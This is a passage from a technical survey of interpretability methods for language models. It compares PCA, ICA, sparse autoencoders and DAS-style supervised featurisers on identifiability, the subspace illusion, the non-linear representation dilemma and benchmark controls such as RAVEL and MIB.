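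Unlabelled data also leaves open how broad a concept should be. A code can reconstruct the vector for Mumbai using separate latents for Asia and for what distinguishes India, or using an India latent that also represents Asia. Sparsity favours the second option, but someone who wants to change only the continent needs the first.

Counterfactual examples supply the missing information because they specify which answers a swap should change and which it should not. The rotated or merged codes get some of these answers wrong, so training can reject them even if they describe the hidden vectors just as well.

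The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect PCA or an SAE to find the concept of a continent just because it reconstructs hidden vectors accurately. But it is a poor explanation for the size of the gap on RAVEL, which also depends on the assumptions built into each method. It also doesn't rule out an unsupervised method whose assumptions fit language models better.

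## Which assumptions and which weaker kinds of supervision are enough

PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding use unlabelled data, and each provably finds the right features if the data satisfy certain assumptions. The hidden vectors of language models may not satisfy them. When they don't, pairs of examples that share some concepts can supply part of the missing information, with much less labelling than DAS needs.

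### Uncorrelated or independent factors

Suppose a model stores its factors z linearly, so that h = Az and each column of A is one factor's direction. If the factors are uncorrelated and the columns are perpendicular with length one, the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors is

$$C = A\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_d^2)\,A^\top$$

The columns of A are then the principal components, and PCA finds them if all the variances differ. If two variances are equal, PCA can't determine the axes for those two factors. PCA also fails if the model stores two factors at 60 degrees to each other, because its axes are always perpendicular.

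A linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty determines even less. Its loss determines the subspace of the leading principal components but not the axes within it, as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) explains. If the decoder's directions are perpendicular, the autoencoder recovers the axes when it is trained to reconstruct the data from the first coordinate alone, then the first two, and so on.

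ICA doesn't need perpendicular directions or different variances, but the factors must be independent. It first rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1, which leaves only an unknown rotation. It then searches for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

This solves a case that defeated PCA, the toy network whose four input combinations are equally common. If we rescale both inputs to −1 and 1, the average fourth power of the coordinate at an angle θ from the first input's axis is

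$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta)^4\big]=1+\sin^2 2\theta$$

This is 1 along the true axes and 2 halfway between them, so minimising it finds the axes. With Gaussian factors it would be 3 in every direction.

Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Two Gaussian factors bring back the rotation problem from the previous section, but a single one is identified once ICA has found the others. Standard ICA also needs at least as many dimensions as factors, which language models may not have. It assumes that the factors are independent too, and RAVEL's attributes clearly aren't.

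### Sparse codes

Sparse coding allows concepts to depend on each other and to outnumber the neurons. It assumes that each hidden vector equals Dz, where D is a dictionary of unit vectors and the code z has at most m non-zero entries.

Whether the code is unique depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the size of the smallest set of linearly dependent columns. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two codes with at most m non-zero entries each. If two such codes z and z′ gave the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0. But z − z′ has at most 2m non-zero entries, fewer than the spark, so z = z′.

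The three directions at 120 degrees in the section on SAEs have a spark of 3, because they add up to zero but no two of them are dependent. The guarantee therefore covers only codes with one active concept. If two concepts can be active, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. In this example, requiring codes to be non-negative removes the ambiguity, so a large spark is sufficient but not always necessary.

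The spark is impractical to compute for a large dictionary, so researchers use substitutes. One is the *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two columns. Codes are unique if μ(2m − 1) < 1. (Wang and colleagues give the looser condition μ(m − 1) < 1, but the three directions satisfy it for m = 2 and still allow two codes.)

Another substitute is the *restricted isometry property*, which means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector:

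$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

If this holds with δ below 1 for all vectors with up to 2m non-zero entries, no two codes can give the same hidden vector.

The coherence condition is too strict for typical SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on vectors with 768 entries. The condition would require μ to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But the Welch bound, which limits how far apart directions can be, puts μ at about 0.033 or higher for any dictionary of this shape. The condition could therefore cover at most 15 active latents. Restricted isometry is less demanding, but verifying it would mean checking every combination of latents.

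These conditions ensure that the code is unique when the dictionary is known. Learning the dictionary as well requires varied data, because if two concepts always appear together in fixed proportions, we can't distinguish them from one concept with a combined direction.

### Do SAEs satisfy the conditions?

An SAE's encoder is nearly linear, since it multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and then sets small values to zero. Finding the best sparse code is much harder, so such a simple encoder may get the code wrong even if the dictionary is right.

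Nelson and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions. They used several random seeds to train top-k SAEs that allow negative latents. The learned dictionaries were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between matched directions, but the encoders often activated different latents. Of the latents active in at least one of two runs, only 49% were active in both. When a slower algorithm computed codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%, so most of the mismatch came from the encoders.

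Dorrell shows that correlated features can still meet his condition for an optimal dictionary, as long as each takes its full range of values while another is off. But this condition is necessary, not sufficient. In the earlier example with two concepts that usually agree, the code that separates them meets the condition, yet the merged code has a lower loss.

The true number of concepts is unknown too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, address this directly.

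### Theorems about recovering concepts

Peng and colleagues assume that a model represents every text as a vector combining at most K of M concepts, and that the dictionary of concepts satisfies a one-sided version of restricted isometry. They also assume that the texts cover every combination of K concepts, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active features, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features.

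In their example, a person often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree" for both. To describe a tree alone, the person then needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". If the two words were "tree" and "sidewalk" instead, the vocabulary would be no larger, and describing a tree alone would take only one word.

The assumption about combinations is strong. For example, we wouldn't expect a model to represent a city's continent as both Europe and Asia at the last token of the city's name.

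A second theorem covers dictionaries with m features, fewer than the true number of concepts. If pᵢ is the share of texts in which concept i is active, a nearly optimal dictionary recovers the concept approximately when

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where the concepts are numbered from most to least common and C is a constant. In other words, common concepts are recoverable if those beyond the m most common are rare enough in total. The theorem requires the right number of active features, and any two concepts must sometimes occur apart.

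The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th concept is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed concepts grows only with the square root of the number of features in the dictionary. A dictionary of 10,000 features would be guaranteed to contain about 100 concepts, multiplied by an unknown constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more.

A third theorem allows hierarchies, in which one concept is active only if another is. It predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents for both, so feature splitting should eventually reverse. Peng and colleagues found some examples of this. In one, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate and then more accurate again as they increased the size of their SAEs. The dip disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that too much sparsity had caused it.

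Different assumptions explain the apparent conflict between this result and Dorrell's finding that an ever larger dictionary ends up with a latent for each direction in the data. Dorrell minimises an L1 penalty without limiting the dictionary's size, whereas Peng and colleagues fix the number of active features and consider dictionaries smaller than the true dictionary. Nobody knows how many concepts a model has, so we can't tell which case applies to a given SAE.

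The theorem for hierarchies also guarantees less than interventions need. Let concept 1 be "Asia" and concept 2 "India", with directions a₁ and a₂. For any λ ≥ 0,

$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1+z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1)$$

Both sides use two latents, which are active on the same texts. But on the right, the India latent's direction contains a negative amount of "Asia", so switching on that latent alone would make the vector less Asian. The theorem identifies when each latent should be active, but not which direction to swap.

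Other theorems deal with SAEs specifically. Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when concepts are extremely sparse, but only if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are concepts. Dorrell describes a 2025 result by Tang and colleagues, in which only the true features minimise an approximate loss that is valid for sufficiently sparse data.

Even if the true features have the lowest loss, training might not find them. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) therefore prove that a particular training algorithm recovers all the features if the hidden vectors are sparse, non-negative mixtures that follow their statistical model. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent is active. For experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they used an improved variant that the proof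 doesn't directly cover. They report that it learned more consistent features than top-k SAEs.

### Different seeds, different latents

If the data and the training method determined the features, two SAEs trained with the same method on the same data would learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two top-k SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

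They then paired the latents to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training SAEs with more seeds gives more latents a counterpart, but with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had none in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a single SAE probably misses many meaningful features. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it.

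In the previous section, one SAE's scores on a version of RAVEL barely varied between seeds, which was weak evidence against ties between different codes. Paulo and Belrose's results weaken that evidence further, because SAEs with similar scores can have different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. But different latents don't prove that the codes are tied. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation in latents to the many local minima of the SAE's loss, so some runs may have ended in worse solutions.

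Peng and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

These results are easier to achieve than Paulo and Belrose's, because a larger dictionary offers more possible matches and only the decoder has to match. Both studies are consistent with common concepts being fairly stable and rare ones much less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents no other SAE shared tended to be the least frequently active.

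### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce almost the same dictionary and codes. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active latents.

They also prove that dictionaries and codes are both nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is low and the data contain enough different combinations and strengths of latents. Restricted isometry must also hold, but only for the combined set of latents active on any two vectors in the data, which is easier to measure than the full condition. The possible disagreement between solutions shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, but real SAEs have sizeable reconstruction errors.

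The table shows the results of changing a top-k SAE for Pythia-160M one step at a time. Similarity and overlap compare runs with different seeds, and the error is the mean squared error for unit-length vectors.

| SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.81 | 40% | 0.166 |
| With negative latents | 0.87 | 63% | 0.177 |
| Also with a restricted isometry penalty | 0.86 | 53% | 0.179 |
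| Also with a multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 38% | 0.148 |

The simplest change helped most. The multi-step encoder brought the overlap to 99.7% on the artificial data, but on Pythia it made the SAEs less stable, even though it reduced the error. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining difficulty is in the optimisation.

Greater stability also didn't make the latents more selective. In a test from SAEBench that switches off latents for one concept and checks the effect on probes for others, the SAE with negative latents scored 0.031, compared with 0.043 for the ordinary one (higher is better).

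Wang and colleagues extended Matryoshka SAEs by putting the latents in a fixed order, to try to improve stability. They prove that this recovers the true dictionary if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2m, its size is known and the concepts can be ranked by frequency. On Gemma 2 2B, the most important latents, between a quarter and half of the dictionary, were more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole was less consistent.

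Stability is necessary for recovering a model's concepts, but not sufficient. PCA gives the same axes every time on the same data, but it had the lowest score on RAVEL. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between top-k SAEs, though the L1 penalty may just favour the same wrong code each time.

### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of examples can help choose between codes that describe single examples equally well. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs of images that differ in some factors but not all, such as two pictures of a robot arm taken moments apart. The learner isn't told which factors changed.

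The rotated Gaussian from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose two examples share their first factor, with values (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, their coordinates are (1.06, 0.35) and (−0.35, −1.06), and neither coordinate matches. Both descriptions fit single examples equally well, but only the original has a coordinate that stays fixed within the pair.

Locatello and colleagues prove that matching the distribution of such pairs is enough to recover the factors, up to their order and a separate, possibly non-linear, rescaling of each. The factors must be independent, continuous and identically distributed, and a smooth, invertible function must turn them into images. The learner must have unlimited data and know how many factors change in each pair. For every factor, there must also be a chance that it is the only one held fixed in both of two randomly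 chosen pairs. This condition would fail if, for example, latitude and longitude always stayed fixed together.

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) proves that training on pairs of examples can't disentangle all the factors if the same factor stays fixed in every pair. Suppose each pair shows the same car from two viewpoints. A code could use the number 1 for "left" with one car and "right" with another. The pairs wouldn't rule this out, because none shows different cars from the same viewpoint.

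In practice, Locatello and colleagues don't know how many factors change between the two images. Their method encodes both images with a VAE and measures how much each coordinate differs. It treats a coordinate as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and replaces its two values with an average. The proof doesn't cover this heuristic. But in experiments with more than 15,000 models on five datasets, they report that the method reliably learned disentangled representations and that they could choose good models without labels, which they couldn't do in their study of single images.

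### Differences between paired texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. One of its examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three ways but share a shape and an object.

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the two hidden vectors. If the model stores concepts linearly, everything the texts share cancels out:

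$$\delta = \tilde h-h = A_V\,(\tilde c_V-c_V)$$

Here V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, c_V holds their values, and the columns of A_V are their directions. A linear encoder r turns δ into a code of changes, and a linear decoder q rebuilds δ from it. Training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta-q(r(\delta))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_0\le\beta$$

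where the L0 norm counts the latents that change.

Joshi and colleagues prove that reconstruction alone recovers the changes only up to a linear mixture. They also prove that if β is set to the true average number of changed concepts, each latent corresponds to one concept, up to scale. This is because mixing concepts makes the code less sparse. For example, if every pair changes one of two concepts, the correct code has one non-zero entry per pair, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives it two.

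The proof requires the directions of the changing concepts to be linearly independent, so there can't be more changing concepts than neurons. For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must together change all the others. The changes must also vary continuously in size, although Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker technical condition would be enough. The concepts can be correlated, and most of them can change in every pair.

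In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues depart from the theory by replacing the L0 norm with L1. They also use as many latents as the hidden vector has entries, because the number of changing concepts is unknown. They report that this recovers known concepts better than ordinary SAEs do. But when they used more latents than there were changing concepts, recovery became much worse while steering improved, so the theorem can't fully explain the steering results.

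They used existing datasets of contrasting texts, but they suggest that any two texts from a dataset could form a pair. Pairing unrelated texts would undermine the main advantage of using differences, because almost any concept could change between them, and there may again be more concepts than neurons.

### Comparison with interchange pairs

DAS and MDAS also learn from pairs, but their training examples contain more information.

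| | Image pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | DAS and MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the two inputs share factors? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the learner know which concept to change? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it get the output that the model should give? | No | No | Yes |
| Is there a proof that it recovers the factors? | Yes, for ideal data | Yes, for linear concepts | No |

The extra information matters for attributes such as country and continent. To separate them, a sparse shift autoencoder needs pairs of cities that differ in continent but not in country, which exist only for a few countries that span two continents, such as Russia. MDAS can use Paris and Tokyo, which differ in both, because the labels change the continent and keep the country as "France". This lets it train on combinations of country and continent that no real city has, though the language model may not be able to represent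 them.

The papers that introduced DAS and MDAS judge features by their performance on test examples and don't prove a recovery theorem. A simple case suggests what such a theorem might look like. Suppose the later layers compute one answer from a·h and another from b·h, and DAS swaps a single direction w of length one. With Δ = h_source − h_base, the swap gives

$$a\cdot h_{\text{new}}=a\cdot h_{\text{base}}+(a\cdot w)(w\cdot\Delta)$$

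This equals a·h_source for every possible Δ only if w points along a (or directly opposite). The desired outputs therefore determine the direction, even if the hidden vectors form a round Gaussian cloud, where PCA and ICA can't single out any direction. To leave the second answer unchanged, w must also be perpendicular to b. If a and b aren't perpendicular, no single direction can meet both conditions exactly, however much data we have.

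## Whether a supervised feature is one the model uses

DAS can find a feature whose swap changes Paris's continent to Asia and leaves its language as French, even if the language model doesn't use that feature to represent continents. DAS only searches for a swap that produces the right answers, and a swap can do that through computations the model never performs on ordinary text.

### Training and testing on the same measure

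Unlike PCA and SAEs, DAS is trained towards the output that the benchmark later counts as correct. Mueller and colleagues write that it is therefore "not surprising" that DAS performs best on MIB. They treat its results as a "skyline" for unsupervised featurisers, a rough measure of how well a linear feature can do when researchers already know which concept they want. DAS isn't a strict upper limit, because the non-linear extensions from the 2025 competition beat it on RAVEL.

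The usual reply is that the benchmarks test DAS on new examples, such as RAVEL's unseen entities and prompts. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification contains only names and objects absent from the public data. A feature that only stored the right answer for each training example would fail these tests. MDAS still led the SAE on RAVEL's unseen entities, so memorisation can't explain its whole lead. Training on the right measure doesn't guarantee success either, since DAS failed on Gemma 2's carry variable.

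DAS's freedom to choose directions helps it beat masked neurons, but also gives it more ways to change the output. Testing on new examples doesn't show whether the model normally uses the direction DAS found, because a direction that can push any city's answer towards "Asia" will do so for unseen cities too.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can succeed through a route the model does not normally use. The swapped direction is a mixture of a *disconnected* direction, whose value differs between the base and the source but affects nothing later in the model, and a *dormant* direction, which could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

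For example, suppose a component has two neurons. The first is 1 for Asian cities and −1 for European ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every city, but the model would answer "Asia" if it rose above 0.5 and "Europe" if it fell below −0.5. Since neither happens on ordinary text, the model gets the continent from some other component.

With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the hidden vectors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping the whole vector gives (1, 0), and the answer stays "Europe" because the second neuron is still 0. Now suppose we swap only the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

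$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)\,v = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second neuron is now 1, so the model answers "Asia". The swap also works with Tokyo as the base and with any other pair of European and Asian cities, and it doesn't affect the language. The feature would have perfect Cause and Iso scores on these cities, even though this component plays no part in the model's ordinary answers about continents.

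DAS training would tend to find the direction at 45 degrees to the first neuron's axis. Swapping the component along a direction at angle θ to that axis changes the second neuron in proportion to sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. This change lowers the training loss, regardless of what the model does with the second neuron on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. An MLP layer expands its input into a long vector of neurons, then multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a shorter one. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer vector have no effect on the layer's output. DAS therefore has many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones.

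One example comes from the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence about two people. DAS found a single direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers that seemed to represent the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), swapping the activation along this direction weakened the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer's activation strengthened it by 8%.

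Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the same position information, and further experiments on the model's components indicated that the model does use this direction. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than MLP layers. This is some reassurance about RAVEL and MIB, which make most of their swaps in the residual stream.

### The reply about causation

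Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they argued that the illusions may be artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the features, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

The two-neuron example shows why the definition matters. We can describe the component by its two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, instead of by a disconnected and a dormant direction. The values along both diagonals differ between Paris and Tokyo, and changing either one alone affects the answer. Swapping the value along the first diagonal raises the second neuron by 1, and swapping the value along the second diagonal lowers it by 1. Described this way, the component has two real causes of the answer, and their effects always cancel out.

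Makelov and colleagues discuss this description and agree that such pairs are possible in principle. But their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair, and they find it implausible that all of these layers represent the concept twice with opposite effects. Their reading seems more useful for explaining the model's ordinary answers, because the two effects cancel on every ordinary input. The dispute matters less for controlling the model, since the swap changes the answer under either reading.

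### When a part does more than the whole

In the example, swapping one direction had more effect than swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is often true of learned features, even when no direction is fully disconnected. On CausalGym, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for swapping the whole vector.

To see how this can happen, let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors. Let w be the gradient, the direction in which the model's preference for the source's answer rises fastest. If the later layers are roughly linear, swapping a direction v of length one changes this preference by

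$$e(v) = (w\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta)$$

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole vector. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest have a negative total. The largest possible effect comes from a direction halfway between w and Δ. Writing φ for the angle between them,

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1+\cos\varphi), \qquad e_{\text{whole}} = \lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi$$

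The best single direction and the whole vector have equal effects if w and Δ point the same way. When the angle between w and Δ is 60 degrees, the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole vector, and at about 78.5 degrees it has three times the effect. At 90 degrees the whole vector has no effect but the best direction still does, as in the two-neuron example.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last hidden vector before the output, where swapping the whole vector is equivalent to replacing the whole input. On a movie-review task, swapping along the direction that DAS learned in Qwen2.5-0.5B had 3.0 times the effect of swapping the whole vector. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. In Llama 3.2 3B, on RAVEL's task of changing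 a city's language, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole vector on all 100 test pairs.

They then replaced the cross-entropy with a squared error that was lowest when the swap had the same effect as replacing the input. This brought the effect close to that of replacing the input across fourteen models, so the excess came largely from the training objective. In earlier layers, DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at most locations, including some where the whole-vector swap had no significant effect. Most of this extra effect came through attention. Swapping along the learned direction could make the model attend to a token more strongly than swapping the whole vector did.

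This matters less for RAVEL and MIB, which mostly count correct answers, so pushing the output further than necessary earns no extra points. But it can still raise their scores. Suppose the base's answer leads the source's by 4 in log odds, and swapping the whole vector shifts the log odds by 3 towards the source's answer, which isn't enough to change the output. A learned direction with three times the effect shifts them by 9, so the output changes to the source's answer and is scored as a success.

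Swapping part of a vector can also score higher than swapping the whole vector for a legitimate reason. In MIB's multiple-choice tasks, for example, swapping the answer's position should often produce one of the base input's letters, but copying the whole vector may also bring over the source input's letter. A higher score for the part is therefore a clear warning sign only when the swap should produce the source input's own answer.

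### Non-linear maps and the theorem

These examples all use linear features. Non-linear featurisers can fit more kinds of representation, but they create a more general problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed as a featuriser, almost any network matches almost any causal model of the same task. Interchange intervention accuracy can then be 100% on every possible pair of inputs.

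In the earlier addition example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Suppose a network has memorised every sum and never computes a carry. A flexible featuriser can still map the hidden vector for 17 + 25 to two coordinates, "carry" and "17 + 25". Swapping in the source's carry value gives "no carry" and "17 + 25". No real input produces this combination, so the featuriser's inverse can map it to any unused hidden vector that makes the network output 32, such as one very close to the vector for 12 + 20. The swap then passes the test even though only the featuriser represents the carry.

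The theorem has five conditions:

- There are countably many possible inputs. This is true of text, and it leaves plenty of hidden vectors that no input produces.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden vectors, so the featuriser can tell them apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for an untrained transformer, ignoring rounding.
- Every layer has hidden vectors that lead to each possible output.
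- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires the network to compute the causal model's variables. They are fairly weak, though the third can fail in models whose final layer can't produce every output.

The theorem only shows that a suitable featuriser exists. That featuriser may need a separate rule for every input, in which case training might never find it and it wouldn't work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, so their experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice.

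### Experiments with untrained models

The first test repeated the original DAS experiment on a small network that compares two equalities. With linear featurisers, accuracy for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, but with non-linear ones it was close to perfect in every layer. This success is weak evidence of how the trained network works, including whether its third layer stores the equalities non-linearly. The most flexible featurisers also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

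Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver in the second part of a sentence is the first or the second person mentioned. Non-linear featurisers reached 100% on untrained models of every size. They also worked, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, neither of which had learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

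The result depended on how Sutter and colleagues split the data. Their training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on names that weren't in the training set, even complex featurisers failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear featuriser still scored 100%, and the linear one scored fairly well.

This is the best reply to the theorem so far, because it shows that a suitable test can distinguish a trained model from a random one. It also shows that "unseen examples" can mean very different things. RAVEL's test on unseen prompts resembles the easier split, so its test on unseen entities protects better against this kind of overfitting.

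### What a linear restriction protects against

A rotation applies the same directions to every input, so it can't map each combination of coordinates to an arbitrary point. Sutter and colleagues tested how much this constraint helps by training small networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" expressions and then combines them. Another evaluates the equivalent expression "B and (A or C)".

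In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear featurisers matched that algorithm almost perfectly from the second layer on, but scored only about 75% for the other. In a network trained to use the second algorithm, they again matched the one it was trained to use, and scored about 65% for the other. With non-linear featurisers, the two algorithms scored almost the same in both networks. The linear restriction therefore helped tell the algorithms apart, although 75% is still high for an algorithm that the network wasn't trained to use.

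Linear featurisers also followed Pythia's progress on the name task more closely. They came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, while the most flexible featuriser scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference.

Restricting a featuriser to be linear doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, which needs only one direction, and it doesn't prevent all overfitting. A linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any two-way labelling of almost any d + 1 points. RAVEL's training set for Llama 2 7B has 400 cities, and each hidden vector has 4,096 dimensions. If each city had just one vector, some direction would separate the cities even if their labels were random. Fitting DAS is harder than fitting a classifier, because its swap must also change the model's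 output. Even so, linear featurisers in the Pythia experiments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

Restricting DAS to rotations can also make it miss real features. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which small recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly. A researcher using only rotations would wrongly conclude that such a network has no variable for the stored items, but allowing any map might lead them to find variables that aren't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and there is no general rule for how much flexibility to allow.

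*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* compares this problem to the older problem of probes that memorise. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that the training objective matters as well as the map, since a linear feature trained with one objective can have several times the effect of one trained with another.

### Concepts that nobody has named

DAS needs someone to specify the concept before training starts. Mueller and colleagues note that a language model may not solve a task with the concepts a person would use. Their carry variable, for example, comes from the way children learn to add on paper, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. DAS's low score for the carry suggests that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't suggest the helix as an alternative.

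A supervised feature can also score highly without being one the model uses. Suppose a model has no feature for continents, only features for smaller regions such as East Asia and Western Europe. DAS can learn a subspace that contains all the region features. Swapping it would change the continent correctly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has a continent feature. Similarly, in DAS's earlier result for word entailment in BERT, the learned feature apparently held the two words rather than the relation between them.

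Iso scores partly guard against this, but they only measure whether a swap preserves the other attributes tested. RAVEL tests six attributes of cities, so it can detect that a continent feature also carries the language or the timezone, but not that it carries the region, the climate or the local food.

More than one account of a model's computation may also fit. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several of its subspaces. Supervised tests can compare the hypotheses researchers have proposed, such as the competing accounts of the price game in Alpaca, but the best of these could still be worse than one nobody proposed. SAEs have a clearer advantage in a different task, searching for concepts that researchers haven't named.

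### Controls

A useful control is to train the same featuriser on a copy of the network with random weights. If it scores nearly as well on the random copy as on the trained network, the score mostly reflects the featuriser's flexibility. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier experiments with DAS and CausalGym sometimes found above-chance results on random models, so linear methods need this control too. The control is less useful for detecting the subspace illusion, because a dormant direction may exist only in the trained model.

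Another check is to shuffle the labels. In RAVEL, we could assign each city a random continent, so that Paris might count as African, and train DAS to produce "Africa" after a swap from Paris. CausalGym's control tasks work on a similar principle, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in 2019. The gap between the real and shuffled scores is more informative than the real score alone. The test has to use cities DAS was trained on, because random labels for new cities can't be predicted, so it measures how much DAS can memorise. We can use unseen entities to test whether the real feature generalises.

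We could test the Iso loss by holding out an attribute. For example, we could train MDAS to change a city's continent without using any prompts about timezones, then check whether the swap preserves the timezone. If the Iso score is much lower for the omitted attribute than for the others, MDAS has probably learned to preserve the attributes it was trained on instead of isolating the continent. RAVEL already has the data for this test, with six attributes per city. Closely related attributes would be the hardest to preserve, but a failure on them might also mean that the model stores the two together.

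Limits on the number of dimensions make memorisation harder. If a feature needs half of the hidden vector, it is weak evidence for a compact representation, so researchers should report accuracy for a range of sizes. They can compare each size with random subspaces. If P projects onto a random subspace with k of the d dimensions, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top P\Delta\big] = \frac{k}{d}\,w^\top\Delta$$

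so in the linear case, a random half of the dimensions transfers about half of the whole vector's effect. A small k is no protection against the subspace illusion, however, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading feature had only one dimension.

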